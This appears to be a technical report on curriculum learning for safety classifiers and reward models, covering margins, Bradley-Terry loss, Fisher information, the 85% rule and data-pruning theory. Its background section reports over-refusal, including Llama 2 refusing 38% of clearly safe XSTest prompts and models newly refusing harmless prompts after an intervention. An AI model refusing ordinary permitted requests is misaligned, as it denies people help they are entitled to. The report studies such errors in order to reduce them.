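# Curriculum learning with near-boundary examples for classifiers and reward models

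## Boundaries, margins and curricula: the background

Curriculum learning trains a machine-learning model on examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, whereas ordinary training shuffles them. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, one obvious kind of hard example is the near-boundary example, which the model can barely tell apart from members of the opposite class. Chatbot developers encounter such examples when they build safety classifiers, which decide whether a request is harmful, and reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human judgement.

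A parent with a toddler could ask a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and why. Someone who intends harm could send the same message, and a safety classifier would have only the text to tell them apart. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open safety classifiers, adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply.

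The reward-model case comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. In one post, a young man wants advice about a date at the beach. One machine-written summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. Another mentions that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. Each omits something the other includes, and either would serve, but a labeller still has to pick one. The researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on the most difficult comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

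### Decision boundary and margin

A two-class classifier typically computes a single number, the score $s(x)$, for each input $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the score into a probability, here that the request is harmful. A score of 2 gives 0.88, −2 gives 0.12, and 0 gives exactly 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the classifier gives both classes equal probability, which here means $s(x) = 0$.

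Let $y$ be +1 for a request labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The margin, $m = y \cdot s(x)$, is how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary, in units of the score. It is negative when the classifier gets the example wrong. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the average logistic loss. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 2.13 at a margin of −2.

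A near-boundary example is one whose margin is close to zero under a particular model or set of human ratings. The Qwen Team found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training data was enough to move borderline test items across the boundary. People and models can also disagree about where the boundary is. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 clearly safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts made by small edits. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, is paired with "kill a person". Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright when run with its original system prompt. Human readers would not call those prompts borderline, but for a model that reacts to the word "kill", they lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

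Examples near the decision boundary deserve attention because classifiers tend to make mistakes there. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) assume that a safety classifier's errors are most likely near its boundary. For a calibrated classifier this follows from the definition, since a calibrated classifier is wrong half the time when it assigns a probability of one half. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) provides some empirical support. After an intervention on three language models, the harmless prompts that the models newly refused lay closer to the safety classifier's boundary than the harmless prompts they still answered. Closeness to the boundary did not account for every error, since the models also still answered some harmful prompts that the classifier had already labelled correctly.

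### A reward model is a classifier of pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Its training data contain no such numbers. They consist of preference pairs, each made of two answers to one prompt with a label saying which is preferred, and something has to connect the labels to the rewards. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds up from the idea that every item has a positive strength $p$, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$, gives

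$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Only the difference counts: adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. To fit the model, one makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

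Suppose the reward model gives the nervous-cyclist summary 1.4 and the other one 1.2, and the labeller prefers the cyclist. The difference is 0.2, so the predicted probability of that choice is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. With the opposite label, the loss would be 0.80. If the second summary were instead gibberish with a reward of −1.6, the difference would be 3, the probability 0.95 and the loss 0.05, or 3.05 with the label reversed. In general, reversing a label changes the loss by exactly the size of the reward difference. When the two rewards are nearly equal, the loss is therefore about the same for either label and is almost no help in judging whether the label is right.

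*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. This matches the classifier exactly if the input is the pair of answers, the score is the first answer's reward minus the second's, and $y$ is +1 when the judge preferred the first. The margin $m$ is then the preferred answer's reward minus the other's, and $-\log\sigma(m)$ equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A reward model's decision boundary is the set of pairs whose answers have equal rewards, and a near-boundary pair has a reward difference close to zero.

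Reward models differ from the safety classifier in two ways. First, the margin belongs to a pair of answers rather than to a single answer. Two excellent answers can form a near-boundary pair, as can two terrible ones, and the same answer may be easy to rank against one answer and nearly impossible to rank against another. Second, the Bradley-Terry model ties closeness to disagreement among judges. If it holds and the rewards are the true ones, people must split almost evenly on a pair with a tiny reward difference, and *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly warns that labels for very similar answers may be noisy and expensive. But a half-trained reward model can also give the same score to two answers when any careful reader would see a difference, and the label for that pair is reliable.

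### Scoring and pacing

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, split a curriculum into two functions. The scoring function gives each example a difficulty value, and the pacing function sets how many examples, starting with the easiest, are available at each training step. Each step draws a small random batch from the available examples, keeping the classes in their usual proportions, and updates the model on that batch. With 10,000 labelled requests, a designer might start with the easiest 1,000 and double the number every 500 steps, so that the whole set is available from step 2,000 onward.

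If the scoring function ranks by margin, this schedule is easy-first, with large-margin requests coming first and near-boundary ones last. Reversing the sort gives a hard-first schedule, which Hacohen and Weinshall call an anti-curriculum. In both versions the open part only grows, so earlier examples stay in it as later ones are added.

*A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) keeps the same division under the names "difficulty measurer" and "training scheduler", but its broader definition admits any planned sequence of reweightings of the data, including schedules that drop the easy examples as training goes on. The broader definition is the useful one here, so in this report a curriculum is a training schedule that changes over time which examples the model gets, or how often it gets them.

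### The proposal of 2009 and the opposite habit

Animal trainers had long worked from easy tasks to hard ones, a method called shaping. In machine learning, Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Selfridge and co-workers, who trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, starting with long, light poles and moving on to short, heavy ones. Jeffrey Elman argued in 1993 that a neural network learns grammar better by "starting small". Rohde and Plaut disputed this six years later. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named the idea in machine learning and formally defined it in *Curriculum Learning*.

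Their definition starts from the target distribution, meaning the examples the model should eventually handle. A curriculum is a sequence of reweighted versions of that distribution, ending with the distribution itself. Along the sequence, the variety of the examples (the entropy of the distribution) keeps rising, and no example's weight ever falls. These conditions don't involve difficulty, so a schedule that started with the hardest tenth of the data and then added the rest could satisfy them. The preference for easy examples came from what they chose to put first, and they said that finding good choices needed far more work.

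Their experiments were small. In one, a perceptron (the simplest linear classifier) saw 200 artificial examples, starting with those that had the largest margins under the true rule. Averaged over 500 repetitions, it ended with a lower error rate than a perceptron that saw its examples in random order. In another, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It did best when it spent half of the 256 allowed training passes on these special cases. Because this network had seen more examples in all, the researchers also trained one on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse. These results show that order can matter, but not that it usually does. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed work from the following decade, answer "yes, but not always" to the question of whether curricula help.

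Much of machine learning had meanwhile favored hard examples. Boosting combines many weak classifiers, giving more weight to examples the earlier ones got wrong, and hard-example mining selects the most difficult examples in each batch. In a second survey, *Curriculum Learning*, Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) note that these opposing strategies have also improved results under certain conditions. Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of difficulty. Hacohen and Weinshall point out that boosting and mining rank examples by their difficulty for the current model, whereas their own curriculum uses a target model, in practice one that has already finished training. Both approaches would choose an example that is easy for the finished model but that the current model still gets wrong.

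The word "boundary" can also mislead, because it can mean either the limit of a model's abilities or the surface between its two classes. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a learner might benefit from working near the frontier of its abilities. They contrast this with active learning, in which an algorithm requests labels for examples near the decision surface to locate it quickly. Advice about one kind of boundary needs further argument before it can be applied to the other.

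### Four things called hard

"Hard" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a scoring function that runs them together will sort the data badly.

An example may be hard because it is near the boundary, where a small change to the input or the model would change the decision. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy.

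An example that a model appears to get wrong may be mislabelled. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI reviewed its safety classifier's remaining failures and judged that most of the harmful requests the classifier had apparently missed were labelling errors in the benchmarks. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product, but such labelling errors are common.

A hard example may be rare or exceptional, with a clear label but few similar examples to learn from. When Bengio and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word, they first left out every passage containing a word outside the 5,000 most frequent. Such passages are not necessarily ambiguous.

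Finally, the example may be beyond the model's capacity, so no parameter setting gets it right without getting another example wrong. If judges prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no Bradley-Terry reward model can agree with all three labels, because the three reward differences must add up to zero.

All of these can produce a high loss, but the size differs. An example exactly on the boundary has a loss of 0.69, while a plainly harmless request mislabelled "harmful", which the classifier places at a margin of −4, has a loss of 4.02. Selecting the examples with the highest loss therefore picks up labelling errors before borderline cases, at least until the model has memorised the errors.

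### What a designer has to settle

The designer of a near-boundary curriculum first has to decide whose boundary to use, since the scoring function could be based on the model in training, a finished and stronger model, or the votes of human judges. A collection of ordinary requests may contain few borderline examples, so Astroware AI generated a benign counterpart for every harmful subcategory in its policy, keeping the topic and vocabulary and changing only the intent or framing. The designer then chooses the order and pace of the examples, which interact with the scoring. If a hard-first schedule uses a score that doesn't distinguish ambiguity from error, it starts by training the model on the errors.

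The designer of a curriculum must decide whether to discard examples with unclear labels, pay for more judges, or stop forcing a choice between labels. The Qwen Team stopped forcing a choice by training pairs of classifiers with different leanings and marking the items on which they disagreed as controversial. It handled plain annotation mistakes in a separate cleaning step. The designer also has to test whether the curriculum had any effect. Introducing the data gradually changes training even when the order carries no information, so Hacohen and Weinshall ran the same procedure with random difficulty scores and with the order reversed. The test set needs as much care as the schedule, because careful judges are most likely to dispute the answer key on the borderline items where a near-boundary curriculum should improve performance.

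## Why near-boundary examples can speed learning or slow it

Suppose every request has a risk between 0 and 1, and is harmful when that risk exceeds a threshold the learner doesn't know. Labelled examples narrow the range where the threshold could be. If a request at 0.30 is harmless and one at 0.52 is harmful, the threshold lies between them, and another example at 0.9 adds no information about where.

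Ten examples drawn at random leave an interval of about 0.18 around the threshold, on average. The chance that none of $n$ examples falls within a distance $u$ to the right of the threshold is $(1-u)^n$, and integrating this over $u$ gives an average gap of $1/(n+1)$. The average gap on the left is the same, so the interval averages $2/(n+1)$, or 2/11 for ten examples, as long as the threshold isn't close to either end of the line. Random examples quickly become wasteful, since the eleventh has only an 18% chance of landing inside the interval.

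A learner that chooses its own examples can query the label at the midpoint of the interval that contains the boundary. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers leave 1/1024 of it. Random sampling needs about 2,047 examples to narrow it as much.

The learner's uncertainty is highest at the midpoint, so the examples it queries are near the boundary under its current model, though they may be far from the true threshold. If the true threshold is 0.3, the learner queries 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.375. Someone who already knew the threshold could teach it with two examples, one just below and one just above.

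The halving depends on several assumptions. The learner has to know beforehand that a single threshold separates the classes. If requests around 0.1 were also harmful, a learner closing in on 0.3 would miss them. The labels have to be correct, because one wrong label at 0.5 discards the half that contains the threshold, and later queries can't recover it. The learner must also be able to get an example at any point. A reward model or a safety classifier has thousands of dimensions instead of one, its boundary is a surface, and it learns by small steps that reduce a loss. For such a model, we need to ask how much a single example can contribute.

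### What one preference pair contributes

For a preference pair with reward difference $d$, the Bradley-Terry loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ has slope $-(1-\sigma(d))$, so training pushes the two rewards apart with weight $1-\sigma(d)$. This weight is 0.50 at $d=0$ and 0.05 at $d=3$, so a near-boundary pair gets about ten times the weight of one that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But the weight keeps growing when the model ranks a pair opposite to its label, reaching 0.95 at $d=-3$. Choosing pairs by this weight would therefore select mislabeled pairs first, just as choosing them by loss does.

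The pair's weight, $1-\sigma(d)$, is also only part of the gradient. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its accuracy and politeness. Let $x$ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected one's, and let $w$ be the feature weights, so the difference in reward is $d = w \cdot x$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $-(1-\sigma(d))\,x$. If the two answers are nearly identical, $x$ is close to zero and the pair barely changes the model.

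A large gradient need not mean that the model learns much, since pairs with contradictory labels pull in opposite directions and cancel. Fisher information is a better measure. It is the average squared gradient when the labels follow the model's own probabilities, and the more of it a dataset contains, the more precisely one can estimate the weights. For a single feature, the label agrees with the model's ranking with probability $\sigma(d)$ and gives a gradient of size $(1-\sigma(d))\,|x|$. With probability $1-\sigma(d)$ it goes the other way, and the size is $\sigma(d)\,|x|$. Averaging the squares gives

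$$\sigma(1-\sigma)^2x^2 + (1-\sigma)\sigma^2x^2 = \sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))\,x^2.$$

The factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 0.25 at $d=0$ and 0.045 at $d=3$, so for a fixed feature difference the information is greatest at the boundary. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a selection rule from Kolossov and colleagues that weights each example by this factor raised to a power $\omega$. The rule favors near-boundary examples when $\omega$ is positive and distant ones when it is negative. A pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the same factor also appears in reinforcement learning of language models. In *ACTOR-CURATOR*, however, Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) select problems by the improvement they expect from each one.

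The feature difference is rarely fixed, however. With a single feature, $d = wx$, so a pair with a small reward difference must also have a small feature difference. Substituting $x = d/w$ makes the information proportional to $d^2\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d\,\big(2\sigma(d)-1\big) = 2,$$

which holds at $d \approx 2.4$, where the model predicts the preference with 92% confidence. The expression equals 0.44 there, 0.20 at $d=1$ and 0.17 at $d=5$. At $d=0.2$, the difference between the two beach-date summaries, it is only 0.01. Under this assumption the near-tie carries about a fortieth of the information in the best pair.

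This result differs from the threshold example because the two learners estimate different parameters. Consider a classifier with score $s = a(x-b)$, where $b$ is the location of the boundary and $a$ is how steeply the score rises across it. The information a label gives about $b$ is $a^2\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which peaks on the boundary. The information it gives about $a$ is $(x-b)^2\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is zero on the boundary and peaks where the score is 2.4 in either direction. The threshold learner estimates $b$, whereas a one-feature reward model estimates only its weight, which corresponds to $a$. The reward model's boundary is fixed, because two answers with equal features get equal rewards whatever the weight is.

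When the reward depends on several features, near-boundary pairs can be informative. An accurate but curt answer and a polite but vague one may differ greatly in accuracy and politeness, yet have a reward difference of zero because those differences cancel. The label on that pair helps show how much politeness is worth relative to accuracy. Two nearly identical answers can also have a reward difference of zero, but their label provides almost no information. A scoring function that uses only the reward difference $d$ gives both pairs the same score.

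### Easy for the best model, hard for the current one

Fisher information doesn't describe how training moves from the current weights to better ones. In *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, Weinshall and Amir (2020) analysed single steps of stochastic gradient descent, each on one example. They measured progress by how much closer a step brings the model to the best model of its kind, the one with the lowest average loss over all the data. Even that model may do badly on some examples.

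One paper gives each example two difficulty values. Its global difficulty is its loss under the best model, and its local difficulty is its loss under the current model. The paper proves that progress falls as global difficulty rises, and that among examples of equal global difficulty, progress rises with local difficulty.

A model with one parameter shows why. Let the parameter start 1 below its best value, and let the loss be the squared distance between the parameter and the label. Each label is equally likely to lie $\Psi$ above or $\Psi$ below the best value, so $\Psi$ measures global difficulty. One gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the parameter a fifth of the way to the label.

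With $\Psi=0$, every label equals the best value. The parameter moves 0.2 toward it, and the squared distance between them falls from 1 to 0.64. With $\Psi=1$, one label moves the parameter by 0.4, and the other doesn't move it because it equals the current value. The squared distance becomes 0.36 or 1, which averages 0.68. With $\Psi=3$, the parameter moves 0.8 toward the best value or 0.4 away from it, and the average squared distance stays at 1. The average movement is 0.2 in every case, but global difficulty scatters the individual movements around that average, which cancels some or all of the progress.

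For linear regression in general, Weinshall and Amir found that $\Psi$ affects expected progress only through the term $-4\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|x\|^2]\,\Psi^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Psi$ is the global difficulty. Because $\eta$ is squared, this term shrinks faster than the progress as steps get smaller. In the one-parameter example, a global difficulty of 1 reduces progress by 11% at a step size of 0.1 but by only 1% at 0.01. The regression theorem therefore gives little reason to sort the data when steps are small.

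The case $\Psi=1$ also shows the effect of local difficulty. Both labels are equally hard for the best model, but the one farther from the current parameter produced all the progress. The current model's error on an example combines what the model has yet to learn with what even the best model gets wrong. When global difficulty is low and local difficulty is high, training can remove nearly all of the error.

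The theory therefore supports both easy-first training scored by a finished model, which sorts examples by estimated global difficulty, and hard-example mining, which selects for local difficulty. But mining is safe only if global difficulty is controlled. Weinshall and Amir proved that without this condition, there are always parameter settings close to the best ones at which a higher current loss slows convergence. When a model has almost finished learning, more training can remove little of its remaining error, so the examples with the highest loss are mostly ones that the best model would also get wrong.

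Their second case, which uses the hinge loss, is closer to the safety classifier. This loss is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises by one for every unit below that, so an example on the best model's boundary has a global difficulty of 1. They measured progress by the angle $\vartheta$ between the current weights and the best ones. As long as $\vartheta$ is below 90 degrees, progress falls steadily as the example's margin under the best model falls, for all margins below $\cos\vartheta$. For margins between $\cos\vartheta$ and 1, they constructed data in which a harder example helps more. The penalty for global difficulty is proportional to $\eta$ in this case, so small steps don't make it negligible. The proof assumes that the examples spread along the boundary in the same way at every difficulty, which holds for simple Gaussian inputs but not in general.

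An example near the best model's boundary tends to slow this kind of learner, while an example near the current model's boundary, or on the wrong side of it, tends to speed it up. The best model isn't available during training, so Weinshall and Amir suggest using a stronger model, or an earlier version from a series of improvements, as a stand-in. If there is no stand-in, they predict that self-paced learning, which prioritizes examples with a low current loss, will do better when difficulty for the best model and difficulty for the current model rise together, as they tend to in noisy data. If the two are uncorrelated, hard-example mining should do better.

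The regression theorem first appeared in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (Weinshall, Cohen and Amir, 2018). It shows that convergence slows as difficulty increases, although the paper's abstract mistakenly states the opposite. The same researchers also trained convolutional image classifiers, to which the theorem doesn't apply, on examples in an order derived from another network. These classifiers learned faster at the start, but their final accuracy improved only sometimes, mainly when the task was hard, the network small or the regularisation strong.

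### The 85% rule

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a learner facing a two-way choice should practise on examples it gets right about 85% of the time. Using this target doesn't require knowing the best model.

Wilson and colleagues model a learner that bases its choice on a noisy internal signal. The signal's mean is $\Delta$, the example's true distance from the boundary, and its noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\beta$, where the precision $\beta$ represents skill. The learner makes a mistake when the noise pushes the signal across zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The learner improves by gradient descent on this error rate, which they assume raises $\beta$ without changing the shape of the noise.

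As $\beta$ rises, the error rate falls at a rate of $\Delta\,\varphi(\beta\Delta)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. This rate is almost zero far from the boundary, where the learner already makes few mistakes. It is also zero on the boundary, where $\Delta = 0$ and the learner is guessing regardless of $\beta$. For a given $\beta$, the rate peaks at $\beta\Delta = 1$, where the example is one standard deviation of noise from the boundary and the error rate is $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.87%.

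A learner with twice the precision needs examples half as far from the boundary to keep its error rate at 15.87%. Holding the error rate constant therefore produces an easy-first schedule without a separate pacing function. Precision then grows as the square root of training time $t$, whereas with examples at a fixed distance and Gaussian noise it grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log t}$.

The optimal error rate depends on the noise distribution. Wilson and colleagues calculated a rate of 18.4% for Laplacian noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and 25% for Cauchy noise, whose tails are heavier still. They also point out that a Bayesian learner with perfect memory would have no optimal difficulty in this sense, because it reaches the same beliefs whatever the order of a given set of examples. Training in batches may also change the optimum, and the derivation covers only two classes.

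Their evidence comes from simulations. A perceptron learned fastest at the predicted error rate, and so did a model of how monkeys learn to judge the direction of moving dots. They also trained a small two-layer network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, or as low or high, while holding its training error at levels between 5% and 30%. Test accuracy varied by around 10% between the best and worst levels and peaked at or near 15% error. Because the levels were five points apart, this experiment is better evidence for intermediate difficulty than for 85% accuracy specifically.

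The mistakes in this rule are the learner's own, on examples with correct labels, so the rule does not justify using a preference dataset in which 15% of the labels are wrong. The rule is also greedy, because it maximises the improvement from the current step regardless of what the learner will need later.

### Plentiful data and scarce data

The value of an example also depends on what else is in the training set. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) shows, in a simplified setting, which examples to discard in data pruning, where part of a dataset is removed before training. A "teacher" perceptron labels $P$ random $N$-dimensional inputs. A second perceptron, the probe, trains briefly and gives every example a margin. A new perceptron then trains to completion on a selected fraction of the examples.

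The new perceptron did best when trained on the examples with the smallest margins if $P$ was large compared with $N$, and on those with the largest margins if $P$ was small. Sorscher and colleagues explain that a learner with little data needs easy, large-margin examples to learn roughly where the boundary lies, and that hard examples make it overfit. A learner with plenty of data soon knows roughly where the boundary is, so further easy examples are redundant. They found the same switch when they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on subsets of the CIFAR-10 image collection.

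In their model, error falls as $1/P$ when examples are chosen at random, because each new example adds less information than the last, as on the line from 0 to 1. Discarding a larger share as the pool grows keeps the information from each retained example near 1 nat, and the error then falls at least exponentially with the number retained. A binary label carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, so the rest must come from the selection, which uses margins from a probe that resembles the teacher and so already contains information about the teacher's boundary. The exponential rate counts only the examples kept. Pruning saves training time, but someone still has to collect the large pool and, for most scoring methods, label it.

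The result depends on the quality of the scores. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, most of the scoring methods that Sorscher and colleagues compared did poorly, and the best could discard only about a fifth of the images without loss. Every method made the classes more unequal in size, so the researchers had to rebalance them. A network already trained on other images needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match its performance with the full set. How much data counts as plentiful seems to depend on the model's earlier training.

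Later work supports the switch between easy and hard examples but adds conditions. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less, because performance drops sharply there. The exponential gains would require pruning at least that aggressively. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), the best choice depends on label quality and the scorer's reliability as well as the amount of data. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) considers a scoring model trained on the same data it prunes, and includes a case where keeping large-margin examples beats training on everything.

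*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives the best possible selection of training examples for a linear classifier with clean labels, squared loss and a scorer that uses the true boundary. When examples far outnumber dimensions, the best selection keeps about twice as many examples as there are dimensions, in a thin band close to the boundary that leaves out the very closest. Simply keeping the hardest examples instead gives an error about 15% higher. With 40 dimensions and 4,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% for the full set and 0.23% for the best 80 examples.

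When dimensions far outnumber examples, keeping the easiest 54% is optimal, but the benefit is small. With 100 dimensions per example, the same theory gives an error of 47.1%, compared with 47.5% for the full set. If the scorer is poor, keeping every example is best.

The tenfold improvement with plentiful data is weaker evidence for choosing hard examples than it appears. With squared loss, error falls slowly as the full dataset grows. Pruning speeds this up to a rate of $1/P$, which the perceptron of Sorscher and colleagues already achieves without pruning. The examples also don't have to be close to the boundary. Dohmatob's formula still gives an error of only 0.38% if the 80 examples come from a band one standard deviation away, with about two-thirds of the data closer in. Most of the gain comes from selecting examples with nearly equal margins, because a linear function can then fit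 labels of +1 and −1 almost exactly. Logistic loss doesn't require such a fit, so a reward model trained with it may not benefit in the same way.

These pruning results concern which examples to keep, and other teacher-student models address the order in which to show them.

### Why the optima differ

In a logistic model, three of the optima come from the curve $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, where $d$ is the size of an example's score. The curve is highest at $d = 0$, and we multiply it by a different power of $d$ for each question about learning.

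| Quantity to maximise | Expression | Best $d$ | Chance of the likelier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about where the boundary is | $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ | 0 | 50% |
| Fall in the error rate as precision rises | $d\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$ | 1.54 | 82% |
| Information about how steeply the score rises | $d^2\sigma(1-\sigma)$ | 2.40 | 92% |

The middle row is the 85% rule with logistic noise in place of Gaussian noise, which lowers the figure to 82%.

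Weinshall and Amir's optimum doesn't fit in the table because it depends on two models. They choose examples to move the model as close as possible to the best parameters in one step, so an example's distance from the current boundary isn't enough to determine its value. The goal in pruning theory is to minimise test error at the end of training on a limited number of examples, and each example's value depends on the others. For example, a borderline request that nearly duplicates another would score just as well on its own but add little to the set.

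A team that pays for each label and needs to locate a policy boundary has good reason to seek out requests near that boundary. If it wants accurate probabilities from the classifier too, it also needs examples farther from the boundary.

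## Scoring how close an example is to the boundary

*Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026) sorts difficulty scores by whether they require information about the task and whether they require a model. A score for closeness to a boundary always requires information about the task, because the boundary depends on the task. For example, "How do I pick a lock?" is near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests but far from the boundary between English and French.

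Simple scores that ignore the task predict difficulty poorly. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) studied 3,647 sentence pairs whose annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence length, word rarity, readability and similar features together explained less than 5% of the variation in annotator disagreement and less than 10% of the variation in how hard the pairs were for three language models to learn.

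*Statistical Measures For Defining Curriculum Scoring Function* (Sadasivan and Dasgupta, 2021) sorted images by the standard deviation of their pixel values. This raised test accuracy by about one point on average, but starting with low-variation images worked best on only three of the six datasets, and starting with high-variation images on the other three.

### Scores from a model's output

Let $p$ be the model's probability that a request is harmful, and let $q$ be the probability it gives to whichever label the request carries. The simplest closeness score is the size of the output, $|s(x)|$, which is small near the boundary. Another is the entropy,

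$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as the model becomes certain. With two classes, both give the same order. Neither needs a label, and each costs one forward pass per example.

Label-free scores tend to rate a confident mistake the same as a confident correct answer. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared eleven model-based difficulty scores across 29 language models. The label-free scores gave similar values to items that nearly every model got right and items that nearly every model got wrong.

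The loss, $-\log q$, uses the label, so it ranks confident mistakes and labelling errors highest. A designer can also take the loss from a separately trained model. Hacohen and Weinshall took their "transfer" score from a classifier trained on the features of a large image network, and their "self-taught" score from an ordinary training run of the same network that they later trained with the curriculum. Either score requires at most one extra training run.

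The separate model, or teacher, has to be good enough for its score to reflect how hard an example is. In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026) sorted test images into five bins by a teacher's score and measured an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on each. The network's accuracy fell from 64% in the easiest bin to 30% in the hardest when the teacher was trained on all of CIFAR-10, but stayed between 42% and 45% in every bin when the teacher was trained on a tenth of the data.

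The scoring model also mustn't have memorised the labels of the examples it scores. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) reports that the training loss of a ResNet-18 after 180 epochs no longer correlated with other difficulty scores, perhaps because the network had fitted almost every image. Cross-validation avoids this problem by splitting the data into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four, which takes about as much compute as four full training runs.

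Kommalage and colleagues tried to improve on $1-q$ by multiplying it by the variance of the probabilities among the wrong classes. A cat that the teacher mistakes for a dog then scores higher than a cat whose remaining probability is spread over nine classes. They argue that this filters out mislabelled images, but it would do so only when the teacher's prediction is spread over many classes. A dog mislabelled as a cat gets close to the maximum score if the teacher confidently predicts "dog". The formula also can't rank examples for a two-class safety classifier, because the variance over a single wrong class is zero, which makes every score zero.

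### Scores from several models or epochs

Ensemble disagreement is one minus the share of models that predict the most common class. It requires one training run per model. Voting ignores confidence, so if five models each give a request a 0.55 probability of being harmful, their disagreement is zero even though the request is close to every model's boundary. Averaging the entropies of the five models' predictions corrects this. Neither measure detects a mistake that all the models share, and Mickus and colleagues found that models often agree overwhelmingly on labels that people dispute.

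Instance hardness is an older ensemble score that uses labels. Smith and Martinez (2013), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks*, defined it as one minus the average of $q$ over a set of learning algorithms. They used nine algorithms, including naive Bayes, a random forest and a neural network, and ran five rounds of tenfold cross-validation, which required fitting 450 models per dataset. Outliers and mislabelled examples both score high. On their 52 datasets, removing the hardest examples improved accuracy more than presenting them last.

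Training dynamics come from a single run. If $q_e$ is the probability of the label after epoch $e$, the two usual scores over $E$ epochs are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e q_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_e (q_e-\mu)^2}.$$

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) uses $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the axes of a map. Examples with high $\mu$ and low $\sigma$ are "easy to learn", those with low $\mu$ and low $\sigma$ are "hard to learn", and those with high $\sigma$ are "ambiguous". The scores take little computation beyond the training run, but they are available only once it is over. Another common score, the area under the margin, averages the gap between the label's probability and that of the most probable other class. With two classes it equals $2\mu - 1$, so it gives no information beyond $\mu$.

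The word "ambiguous" is misleading here. An example whose predicted probability stays at 0.5 throughout training is exactly on the boundary, but its $\sigma$ is zero. An example that the model learns late has a large $\sigma$, even if it ends far from the boundary.

### Scores from edits and from people

Distance to the boundary can also mean the smallest edit that changes the class:

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{such that } x' \text{ gets the other class}.$$

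For a linear classifier with output $s(x)$ and weights $w$, the Euclidean distance from an example $x$ to the boundary is $|s(x)|/\|w\|$, so it ranks examples in the same order as $|s(x)|$. For a neural network, finding the smallest edit that changes the class takes a search with many forward passes per example. If people decide when the class has changed, they have to judge every candidate edit.

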